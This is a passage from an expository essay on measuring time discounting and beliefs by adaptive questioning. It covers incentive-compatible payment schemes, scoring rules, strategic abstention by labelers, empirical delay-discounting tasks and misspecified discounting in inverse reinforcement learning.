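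The theorem as stated would be false if the analyst literally carries out the agent's last choice. In the seven-amount search, the last question is always about $10, $30, $50 or $70. An agent who answers as if her certainty equivalent were $40 ends by choosing the gamble over $30, so she can't get the $40 by reporting it. With probabilities that fall by just over half, agents with certainty equivalents of $30 and $40 would both report $50, though the analyst could allow for this.

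### Fixing the paid question in advance

The agent may be tempted to lie because her answers affect which questions the analyst might pay on. The analyst can remove this temptation by drawing the paid question from the full list before the experiment starts. He then runs the binary search and uses her answers to fill in her choices for the rest of the list.

Suppose the analyst randomly draws one of the eight amounts from $10 to $80. If the agent with a certainty equivalent of $30 claims that it is $50, she doesn't make any amount more likely to be drawn, and one time in eight she gets the gamble when she would have preferred the $40. Truthful answers are therefore best for her, and the analyst doesn't need to correct them for misreporting.

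| Sure amounts on the list | Questions in a binary search | Chance of payment on the top amount under Echenique and Prasad's condition | The same, if it falls by just over half per step | The same, if he draws the paid question in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | below 1 in 268 million | about 1 in 128 | 1 in 8 |
| 200 | 8 | below 10^(−517) | about 10^(−60) | 1 in 200 |

*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) gives the general justification for random payment. It assumes only that an agent prefers one random payment to another if it is better for her however the draw turns out. Under this assumption, paying the agent according to her answer to one randomly chosen question is essentially the only incentive compatible mechanism. The result does not hold for binary search when the draw is limited to the questions asked, because the agent's answers change which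 questions those are.

Random payment may also fail for reasons unrelated to adaptive questions. In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy tested it on a price list for risk and reported that it becomes incentive compatible when the choices are separated. A binary search already separates them because it shows the agent one pair at a time.

Sometimes the analyst can't fill in the whole list from her answers. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) describe a solution they credit to Johnson and colleagues. The analyst defines every question he might ask and asks only some of them. At the end he draws one question from the full set. If she has already answered it, he carries out her answer, and otherwise he asks it then.

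Agranov and colleagues didn't use this procedure in their own experiment, which compared people's choices for themselves with their choices for someone else. On a first price list, for example, the median participant valued $16.50 today as much as $19.75 in a week. Later lists offered the other person amounts calculated from each participant's own answer, so a participant could in principle distort that answer to improve the later offers.

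Agranov and colleagues think participants were unlikely to have answered untruthfully for gain. Participants faced several versions of the questions in varying order, and the formulas hid the link between the lists. The measured preferences also resembled those in earlier studies, and truthful answers are best for anyone who treats each question separately. The hidden link seems the strongest argument, but it depends on participants not understanding the procedure. Resemblance to earlier results is weaker evidence, since it would not reveal a small or occasional distortion.

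They also cite two adaptive methods whose developers found that participants rarely game them. One is the method in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, which starts from a probability distribution over the parameters, updates it after each answer and picks the most informative next question. Participants would find it much harder to predict the effect of a lie in this procedure than in a binary search, but an analyst who explains the method fully can't rely on that difficulty.

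### Beliefs about several states

Echenique and Prasad's second application concerns an agent's beliefs. There are n possible states of the world, such as rain, snow and sun tomorrow, and the agent gives them probabilities q₁, …, qₙ that add up to 1. An option lists a payment for each state, and she values it at its expected payment, so the probabilities take the place of discount weights.

Economists often ask people to divide a budget between states instead of choosing between two options. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. The analyst first lets her buy $100 payable if it rains, $100 payable if it doesn't, or a mixture of the two. If she puts everything on dry weather, he makes that bet more expensive, so that next time she can buy $150 on rain or $75 on dry weather. If she puts everything on rain, he does the reverse.

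One of her two choices is paid at random, so her truthful answers are worth (70 + 52.50)/2 = $61.25 on average. If she first pretends to favour rain, her choices are worth (30 + 105)/2 = $67.50, because her second choice can then be $150 if the weather is dry. Echenique and Prasad find that this lie earns her more on average whenever she thinks rain is between a quarter and half as likely as dry weather.

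Comparisons between two options are just as easy to manipulate. The obvious method is to search for each probability separately by offering a choice between a sure payment and $100 if state i occurs. The usual measure of error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the n probabilities. To keep it below ε, the analyst can find each probability to within 2ε/n, which takes on the order of n log(n/ε) questions in total. With three states and ε = 0.01, that is seven questions per state, or 21 in total.

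Suppose the analyst pays on the last question, and the last search is about sun. The agent gives sun a probability of 0.2, and the possible sure payments are $12.50, $25 and so on up to $87.50. If she is truthful, she ends by choosing the bet on sun, which is worth $20 to her, over $12.50. If she pretends to be almost certain of sun, she turns down $50 and $75 and then accepts $87.50. Everyone else has the same reason to give these answers, whatever they believe, so the analyst can't infer their beliefs from the answers. Searching the states in random order doesn't help, because she can wait to see which state is left.

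### Paying with a scoring rule

The analyst can solve the problem by listing possible beliefs, close enough together that one is within ε of the agent's true belief, and assigning each belief an option that is best for an agent who holds it. If options assigned to beliefs closer to her own are also better for her, he can have her compare the options one by one, keep her choice each time, and give her the final winner. A lie can only leave her with a worse option. But the method is slow, because for n states the list has on the order of (n/ε)ⁿ beliefs, which is 27 million for three states and ε = 0.01.

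Echenique and Prasad use the spherical scoring rule to assign the options. The option for belief q is

s(q) = q/‖q‖,

where ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. If the agent's belief is q and she receives the option for q′, her expected payment is ‖q‖ times the cosine of the angle between q and q′. It is highest when q′ = q and falls as the angle grows.

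If an agent gives rain, snow and sun the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each unit is $100, her best option pays $81.11 for rain, $48.67 for snow and $32.44 for sun. Her expected payoff is $61.64. If she pretended that the probabilities were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it would now be $29.54.

Their faster mechanism uses the same options but chooses the comparisons differently:

1. Start with every belief as a candidate.
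2. Draw a random direction v in n dimensions. If the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to v doesn't separate any candidates, draw again.
3. Find two candidates whose options differ by a multiple of v, and ask the agent to choose between those options.
4. Discard every candidate that would have chosen differently.
5. After the last round, report any remaining candidate and pay the agent the option she chose in that round, according to the state that occurs.

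A truthful answer shows which side of the surface her belief lies on. The mechanism therefore learns as CAL does, by asking only about pairs on which candidates disagree. The VC dimension is proportional to n and the disagreement coefficient is at most π√n, so reaching a total variation distance of ε takes on the order of n^(3/2) log n × log(n/ε) questions.

The last step of this calculation assumes that two beliefs are no farther apart than their options, which isn't always true. For example, the beliefs (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are 0.141 apart, but their options are 0.111 apart. Beliefs can be up to about √n times as far apart as their options, but the proof's conclusion still holds. The options are within 2ε/n of each other, and the total variation distance between the beliefs is at most √n times that, or 2ε/√n, which is no more than ε for four or more states. For two or three states, a closer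 calculation also shows that the distance is at most ε.

The proof of incentive compatibility relies on the cosine being flat at its peak. If an option is within a distance λ of the agent's ideal one, she loses at most λ²/2 in expected payment. After enough truthful answers, all the remaining candidates have options within 2ε/n of the ideal. She then receives an option at most 2ε²/n² worse than the best possible, so lying can gain her no more than that. With three states (n = 3), ε = 0.01 and a unit of $100, the most she could gain is about a fifth of a cent.

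If the analyst will tolerate a gain from lying of at most τ, the mechanism needs on the order of

n^(3/2) log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

questions. These guarantees hold with high probability, since the directions are random.

The agent might still lie for the small gain that the mechanism permits. Echenique and Prasad show that such a lie wouldn't mislead the analyst if he ran the mechanism to an accuracy slightly finer than ε/3. She would get a worse option by pretending to hold a distant belief than by telling the truth. She might gain slightly by pretending to hold a nearby belief, but his estimate would still be within ε of her true one.

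They say that their mechanism differs from the fastest naive methods only by subpolynomial factors. That is true of its accuracy, but the mechanism needs about √n log n times as many questions, and √n is a polynomial factor. With 100 states, √n alone is 10.

The analyst could avoid the extra factor by drawing a state and a sure payment in advance and then running the naive searches. But in Echenique and Prasad's model, he must carry out the agent's last choice.

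A payment rule that rewards truthful answers in theory may not do so in practice. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed experimental tests and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers.

### A truthful search for the discount factor

Discounted utility is a weighted sum too, so the same rule can reward truthful answers about δ. Echenique and Prasad don't work out this case, but since δ is a single parameter, learning it this way takes only a few more questions than ordinary binary search.

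Suppose each option pays $100/√(1+z²) in period 1 and z times as much in period 2, for some z between 0 and 1. An agent who discounts exponentially by a factor δ values the option with z = δ most. If δ = 0.83, that option is worth $129.96 to her in period-1 money, and the option with z = 0.3 is worth about $10 less.

To test whether δ is above 0.5, the analyst offers the agent a choice between $70.71 in each period (z = 1) and $98.99 in period 1 plus $14.14 in period 2 (z = 1/7). Both options include $70.71 in period 1 and $14.14 in period 2, so this is an ordinary choice between $28.28 in period 1 and $56.57 in period 2, with the same money added to both sides. For each later question, he picks two values of z in the remaining interval, one on each side of its midpoint, so that an agent with δ at the midpoint would be indifferent between the two options. At the end, he pays her the option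 she chose last.

After k truthful answers, δ and the z of the option she receives lie in the same interval of length 1/2^k, so with eight questions she gets within about a tenth of a cent of the best possible value. If she lies to gain the remainder, she has to end up with an option at least as close to her ideal as the one truthful answers would get her. The analyst's estimate can then be off by at most 2.5/2^k, which is slightly less than 0.01 when k = 8. He therefore needs eight questions for an accuracy of 0.01 whatever her strategy, compared with six if he could trust her. As in the original search, the number of questions grows only as log(1/ε).

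Nobody has yet found a general measure of how many questions incentive compatible learning takes, comparable to the VC dimension for learning from random labelled pairs, and Echenique and Prasad leave this as an open problem. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) answers a related question about agents who directly report their type, such as their favourite product, and receive a reward that depends on the report and a random draw. A truthful report must give an outcome at least as good as any lie would for every draw, and a strictly better one for at least one draw. Whether a reward rule can meet this requirement depends on two geometric properties of the set of types, which the paper calls connectedness and face consistency.

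People can also manipulate what a learner observes about them, rather than the labels. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) finds that, in this setting, asking only for informative labels gives stronger guarantees than earlier passive methods.

### Refusing to answer

An agent paid for each answer can profit without lying, by refusing the questions from which the analyst would learn most. Yan and Zhang (2024) study this behaviour in *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, motivated by workers who label data for a model that will replace them. The learner has a fixed pool of questions and can ask each one only once. The labeler may answer truthfully or abstain, and earns one unit per answer, but only if the learner can identify the right member of the family in the end.

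The main example combines two kinds of question about the same unknown. One kind compares the unknown with a threshold, so binary search can find the right one of n possibilities with about log₂ n answers. The other kind asks about one possibility at a time. A labeler who refuses all the threshold questions forces the learner to try the possibilities one by one, and earns on the order of n units.

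An agent paid per answer could do the same with questions about discounting, by refusing every two-period offer and answering only the hundred three-period pairs described earlier. She might then be paid for 99 answers instead of seven. This works only if the analyst is limited to a fixed pool of questions. If he can write new two-period offers, she has to keep refusing them, and he can see what she is doing.

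Refusals also give information away, because the labeler has to leave the learner able to identify the truth. Yan and Zhang illustrate this with five possible sets of answers to three yes-or-no questions:

| Possibility | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no |
| E | yes | yes | yes |

If the labeler refuses question 1, there is no longer any way to distinguish A from B or C from D. A labeler who wants to be paid would not refuse it if the truth were A, B, C or D, so the learner can infer that the truth is E without paying for any answers.

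Yan and Zhang's algorithm keeps only the possibilities that the remaining questions could still single out, and asks the question that divides them most evenly. With N possibilities, it pays for at most ln N times the best achievable worst-case number of answers, plus one. If no possibility remains, the learner knows that the labeler can't or won't let him succeed, and stops. Ordinary halving lacks this check. In one of their constructions, it pays for answers in proportion to the size of the pool, while their algorithm pays for only about the logarithm of that size.

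The payment terms matter when each question has several parts, as when the learner wants to learn several parameters at once. If the labeler earns the full fee for answering any one part, she can sometimes make the learner pay for more answers than he would need if he learned each part separately. Yan and Zhang prove that she can't do this if she is paid only when she answers every part, provided that what the learner knows about one part never restricts what is possible for another.

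## Trials with people, and agents outside the assumed family

Psychologists already measure patience by binary search, with as few as five questions. They usually ask about imaginary money, so participants have no incentive to lie or to answer carefully. *A 5-trial adjusting delay discounting task* (Koffarnus and Bickel, 2014) introduced the most common version, which uses the choice described earlier between half a sum now and the whole sum later, and changes only the delay from one question to the next.

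### From a delay to a discount rate

Psychologists count the delay D from today and write the hyperbolic value of a sum A as A/(1 + kD), where k is the discount rate per day, so an immediate payment keeps its full value. At the agent's indifference delay, the later sum is worth half its amount, so kD = 1 and k = 1/D, the reciprocal mentioned earlier. If $100 in 50 days is worth $50 now to the agent, her rate is 0.02 per day.

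The delays form a fixed list of 31. In the software manual by Borchert (2018), a binary search starts at the sixteenth delay, three weeks, and then moves 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 place up or down the list, so five answers place the agent in one of 32 gaps. Suppose her indifference delay is 100 days. She accepts three weeks but refuses two years. If the next three delays are four, two and three months, she refuses the first and accepts the other two. Her answers place her indifference delay between three and four months, and k between about 0.008 and 0.011.

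*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives the range of the 32 possible results as one hour to 25 years, in roughly logarithmic steps. Neighbouring results therefore differ by a factor of about 1.5 on average. A sixth question doubles the number of results to 64, which would reduce the factor to about 1.2 over the same range. Researchers have instead used much of this gain to widen the range. The six-question version that Stein and colleagues used with smokers runs from 4 seconds to 90 years, and its neighbouring results still differ by a factor of about 1.4.

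### Agreement with longer tasks

The usual longer task holds the delay fixed and searches for the immediate sum worth as much to the agent as the later one. It repeats this at several delays and fits a discount curve to the results. With seven delays and six questions at each, the agent answers 42 questions. *Think fast* (Stein, Sze and colleagues, 2017) cites times of 3.3 minutes for this task and 25 seconds for the five-question one.

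The latest comparison is in *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population*, the Japanese study mentioned earlier. Its 63 students took both tasks, and the logarithms of their two discount rates had a correlation of 0.77, or 0.71 without the 15 students who gave irregular answers on the longer task. In 2017, Stein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 among 131 overweight or obese adults. Koffarnus and Bickel's original trial, with 111 students, also found that the two tasks gave similar and correlated rates.

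A high correlation means that both tasks rank people in much the same order, but it would be just as high if one task doubled everybody's rate. In the 2017 study, the five-question task gave higher rates than the longer one, and Koffarnus and Bickel had seen a slight difference in the same direction. This may be because people pay most attention to whatever changes between questions, so they may give more weight to the wait when the delay changes.

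### Stability over time

An analyst who wants to predict later choices also needs the parameter to remain stable. García-Rangel, Reyes-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers*, tested 86 young adults twice, two weeks apart, with a halving search over amounts at each of five delays. The two sets of results were strongly correlated, although half the participants had done an exercise meant to make them more patient. The exercise had no detectable effect.

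*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) found an average correlation of 0.67 between first and second tests across 262 measures of delay and probability discounting. Reliability was highest for adults, for money and for tests less than a month apart. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports lower correlations for delay discounting, between 0.52 and 0.59.

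The form of the question may matter too. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* followed 97 adults and found a correlation of 0.71 when they chose times, but only 0.42 when they chose sums of money. Both figures come from the paper's table. The text gives 0.66 instead of 0.71, but the table lists 0.66 as the correlation between the two measures on a single occasion.

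With a correlation of 0.67, a person's results can still vary a lot between tests. King, Rockwell and colleagues (2026), in *Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress*, gave the six-question task to 222 people and found a standard deviation of 2.13 in the natural logarithm of k for $100. If each result is a stable rate plus an independent disturbance, and the correlation of 0.67 applies to this group, the disturbance has a standard deviation of 2.13 × √0.33, or about 1.2, which is a factor of about 3.4 in k. Neighbouring results on King and colleagues' list differ by a factor of only 1.3. A seventh question would make the list finer, but a person's results already vary between tests by far more than the list's current spacing.

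### A staircase for 76 countries

Economists have used a similar search on a much larger scale. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, by Falk, Becker and colleagues, describes the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure patience, interviewers asked five questions, each a choice between 100 euros today and a larger sum in 12 months. The sums were in local currency, scaled to median income.

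Each question offers an agent 100 euros now or a larger payment in a year. If her yearly discount factor δ is 0.83, she is indifferent when the later payment is 120.48 euros. She waits for the first offer, 154 euros, and then for 125. She takes the 100 euros when the later payment is 112 or 119, and waits again for 122. Her answers place δ between 0.82 and 0.84.

The 31 possible offers run from 103 to 215 euros, matching annual interest rates from 3 to 93 percent in steps of 3 points, compounded twice a year. Because the survey varies the later payment, it has to cap that payment, and everyone who refuses 215 euros gets the lowest score, whether their discount factor is 0.45 or 0.05.

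Falk and colleagues chose the questions by having 409 German students make paid choices and answer a long list of survey items, then keeping the items that best predicted the paid choices. They also tried the survey on more than 220 people in 22 countries. Some participants in countries with high inflation said their answer would depend on next year's prices, so the final version asks people to assume no inflation.

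Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, repeated the test of the items with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. To measure patience, they had the students make 50 choices between money today and money in a year, with real payments at stake. Hypothetical choices like those in the staircase predicted the students' paid choices better than their ratings of their own patience did, and the same held for the other preferences. The correlations varied between countries and were sometimes small. The results are good evidence for using such staircases to compare groups, but weaker evidence for relying on one person's five answers.

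### Adaptive designs that allow for mistakes

The adjusting-delay task and the staircase are ordinary binary searches, so neither can recover from an early mistaken answer. Bayesian designs can recover because, like the median search described earlier, they never rule out a value completely. They can also vary the amounts and the delay together.

In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting using a Bayesian learning algorithm* (2020), Ahn and colleagues compared such a design with a conventional staircase in students, patients with substance use disorders and online workers. In all three groups, the Bayesian design reached a retest reliability of at least 0.95 within 10 to 20 questions, and its estimates were three to five times as precise as the staircase's. If patience drifts as much as the meta-analysis suggests, reliability this high is possible only when the two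 tests are close together. It is therefore stronger evidence that the method adds little noise than that its results stay valid for long.

DOSE, the adaptive method from the previous section, can estimate attitudes to risk and time together. Its developers found it about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations, and its estimates were more stable over time in a survey of 2,000 Americans. For an analyst who expects mistaken answers, ten or twenty adaptive questions are better than five questions of pure halving. But the Bayesian design still assumes a family of agents described by k, so its distribution over k can't put any probability on an agent who has no k.

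### Questions that people cannot judge

Baum and Lang's *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used* (1992) confirmed the old worry that a learner may compose questions nobody can judge. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with an algorithm that composed its own images and asked a person to label them. To find the boundary between two digits, the algorithm took an image of each and did a binary search along the line between them. An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is a blend of the two, and many of these blends didn't look like any digit, so people could not label them sensibly.

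Two-payment offers mostly avoid this problem because the midpoint between two offers is another ordinary offer. Halfway between $50 and $100 is $75, and a person who understands the first two amounts understands the third. She may find it hard to choose between options of nearly equal value, but she knows what they are. Plans with 100 payments of alternating size, like those built from polynomials earlier, would probably puzzle a participant as much as the blended digits did.

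Even questions about simple payments can become absurd if the search goes far enough. King and colleagues' list of delays starts at about 26 seconds, and few people can have a settled view on whether $100 in 26 seconds is better than $50 now. Stein and colleagues used each smoker's indifference delay to space the payments in a later set of questions, with up to nine payments in a series. For someone with an indifference delay of 90 years, the last payment would come after 810 years. Stein and colleagues' conclusions held when they repeated their analysis without the participants who had received unrealistic delays.

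### Every sequence of answers fits

Binary search needs few questions because it never asks one whose answer follows from earlier answers. For the same reason, no sequence of answers can show that a participant falls outside the assumed family. Each of the 32 possible sequences in the five-question task yields a discount rate, even if the participant always presses the left-hand button or chooses by tossing a coin.

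Researchers therefore add questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the participant would prefer $50 now or $100 now. King and colleagues excluded 10 of the 247 people who completed their survey for failing at least one such check. In longer tasks, researchers can also check answers against each other, because the value of a later payment should fall as the delay grows. Of the 172 discount curves that García-Rangel and colleagues collected, 33 failed the usual tests of regularity. In ten of these, the value rose substantially from one delay to the next, which no weights that fall with delay can explain. The other 23 fell too little between the shortest and longest delays. Either an inattentive participant or a very patient one could produce such a curve.

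None of these checks detects an attentive person who discounts differently from how the analyst assumes. Suppose a hyperbolic agent has α = 0.5, but the analyst believes she discounts exponentially. He offers her a choice between b dollars in period 1 and $100 in period 2. She is indifferent when b is 100 × 1.5/2 = $75, so he concludes δ is 0.75. More questions about these two periods would only bring his estimate closer to 0.75. If he had used periods 10 and 11 instead, she would have been indifferent at 100 × 6/6.5 = $92.31, and he would have concluded δ was 0.92.

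Both searches measure an exchange rate correctly, but the analyst errs in extending it to other periods. To this agent, $1 million in year 50 is worth about $57,700 in year 1, whereas under exponential discounting with δ = 0.75 it would be worth 76 cents.

Published estimates show a similar pattern. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes Frederick and colleagues' comparison of many studies, in which the estimated discount factor rose with the length of time the questions covered. The relationship disappeared when they left out studies covering a year or less. That would fit a special penalty on the near future better than steadily falling impatience, but the studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them is a poor test of which discount curve is right.

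### What a second search costs

A second search with a later pair of periods reveals the mistake. At an accuracy of 0.01, it takes six more questions, or 12 in total. The first search leaves a range of 0.75 to 0.766 and the second leaves a range of 0.922 to 0.938, and no exponential agent could produce both.

If the analyst only wants to test the family, he needs fewer questions. Given the result of the first search, exponential discounting predicts that the agent will take $84 in period 10 over $100 in period 11. The hyperbolic agent takes the $100, so a single question refutes the family. With the $2 of logit noise used earlier, either type of agent would give the wrong answer less than 2 percent of the time, and a few repetitions would be enough to tell them apart. To catch departures in both directions, the analyst needs two questions, one with an offer slightly above the predicted range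 and one slightly below it.

Refuting one family doesn't identify the right one. Suppose the analyst next assumes quasi-hyperbolic discounting and searches periods 2 and 3, where the agent's exchange rate is 2/2.5 = 0.8. With δ = 0.8 and β = 0.9375, this family fits both early exchange rates exactly. The analyst needs a third search, at later periods, to find that it is wrong too.

| Discounting assumed | Periods used for the fit | Exchange rate, periods 1 and 2 | Periods 2 and 3 | Periods 10 and 11 | Value in period 1 of $1,000 in period 11 |
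|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, α = 0.5 (correct) | any pair | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 | $231 |
| Exponential | 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | $56 |
| Exponential | 10 and 11 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | $449 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 and 2, 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | $101 |

Late periods are useful for testing the hyperbolic family as well. Its exchange rate between periods 10 and 11 is (1 + 10α)/(1 + 11α), which is above 10/11 for every α. Every hyperbolic agent, however impatient, therefore prefers $100 in period 11 to $90 in period 10, so an agent who takes the $90 belongs to some other family. The same pair is a poor choice for estimating α, because agents with very different values of α have nearly the same exchange rate between those periods.

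The number of answers needed again depends on the number of periods if the analyst wants to confirm, without relying on any formula, that all the agent's weights are close to those he predicts. After he scales the first weight to 1, the other T − 1 weights form a point in T − 1 dimensions, and from each answer he learns only which side of a flat boundary the point is on. Enclosing a point takes at least two boundaries on a line, three in a plane, and T in T − 1 dimensions. For 100 periods he therefore needs at least 100 answers, including those from the original search.

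### Testing the curve with a series of payments

Stein and colleagues ran a different check in their study of smokers, using each participant's first result to design the second search. They first found D, the delay at which the participant was indifferent between $900 later and $450 now. They then divided the $900 into three or nine equal payments, the first after a delay of D and the rest at intervals of D. The alternative was a smaller total in the same number of payments, starting at once. A six-question search found the smaller total at which the participant was indifferent.

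An exponential agent shouldn't care how many payments there are. Delaying the whole series by D multiplies its value by the same factor as delaying a single payment, so she remains indifferent at $450. For a hyperbolic agent, D = 1/k, so the weights on payments now, after D, after 2D and so on are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With three payments, the indifference total S satisfies

(S/3)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 300(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4).

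This gives S = $532. With nine payments, it rises to $614.

Bundling the payments increased the value that the 302 smokers placed on the later option. This is evidence against exponential discounting, and the change is in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts. The effect was stronger for the half of participants who chose between losses instead of gains. That group also discounted less to begin with, so a rate measured with gains does not reliably predict choices about bills or debts.

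### When the stakes and the wording change the answer

People's patience also depends on the amount of money, a departure from the model that is separate from the shape of the curve. In the proof of Proposition 3.6, the analyst can fix any amount ρ because it cancels. King and colleagues ran the search twice with each participant, once for $100 and once for $10,000. The participants' average rates, computed from the logarithms, imply that $100 loses half its value in about 87 days and $10,000 in about 400. An analyst who measures patience with small sums will therefore underestimate it for large ones.

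Curved utility is harder to notice. If an agent values money by its square root, half a sum gives her 71 percent of the utility of the whole. If she is indifferent between half the sum now and the whole sum after a delay D, then 1 + kD = √2 and k is only 0.41/D. The formula k = 1/D therefore gives 2.4 times her true rate. Changing the stakes won't reveal the error, because the 71 percent is the same for any sum.

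Even how the options are described can change the answer. Koffarnus and Bickel found lower discount rates when the question spelled out the zeros, as in "$500 now and $0 in two weeks". The added words don't change the plans, and in the model a label depends only on the plans. The Healthy Brain Network's *5-Trial Adjusting Delay (Temporal Discounting) Task*, part of a large study of children's mental health, includes both wordings. Each participant takes it six times, with rewards ranging from $10 to $1 million and one version about a favourite snack.

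*Perceived reward certainty in the assessment of delay discounting* (2025) notes that standard questions also don't specify how certain the later payment is. If an agent with δ = 0.92 thinks next year's money has a 10% chance of not arriving, she will answer as if δ were 0.83. Telling her that the payment is certain helps only if she believes it.

A deeper doubt concerns what the parameter measures. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found almost the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. People whose choices were inconsistent, or who were unsure of their answers, showed the pattern more strongly. Enke and colleagues conclude that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing delayed payments. If so, the same person might choose differently with a calculator, and a hyperbolic curve may predict her choices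 well without describing how much she cares about the future.

### Misjudged discounting when the rewards are unknown too

So far the analyst has known the payments and lacked only the discount factor. In inverse reinforcement learning, he tries to infer the rewards an agent is pursuing from her behavior, and he usually has to assume a discount factor to do so. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even a slight error in the assumed discounting can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards.

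Suppose, for example, that an agent receives 900 for entering a certain room, loses 100 for each further period she stays and loses 1,000 when she leaves. With δ = 0.9, every visit is worth exactly 0 to her. If she leaves after one period, for instance, she gets 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. An analyst who assumes δ = 0.9 therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether these rewards exist.

If her discount factor is really 0.8, the same short visit is worth 900 − 0.8 × 1,000 = 100, so she would go out of her way to enter the room. Multiplying all three numbers by 1,000 still makes no difference to an agent with δ = 0.9, but for one with δ = 0.8 the room would outweigh almost anything else. The analyst's data can't rule this out, because he would expect the same behaviour either way.

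Measuring the discount factor separately, with payments of known size, would remove this error. That may not be enough for people, who seldom discount exponentially. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that such an agent's behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough about her rewards to determine the best course of action for her.
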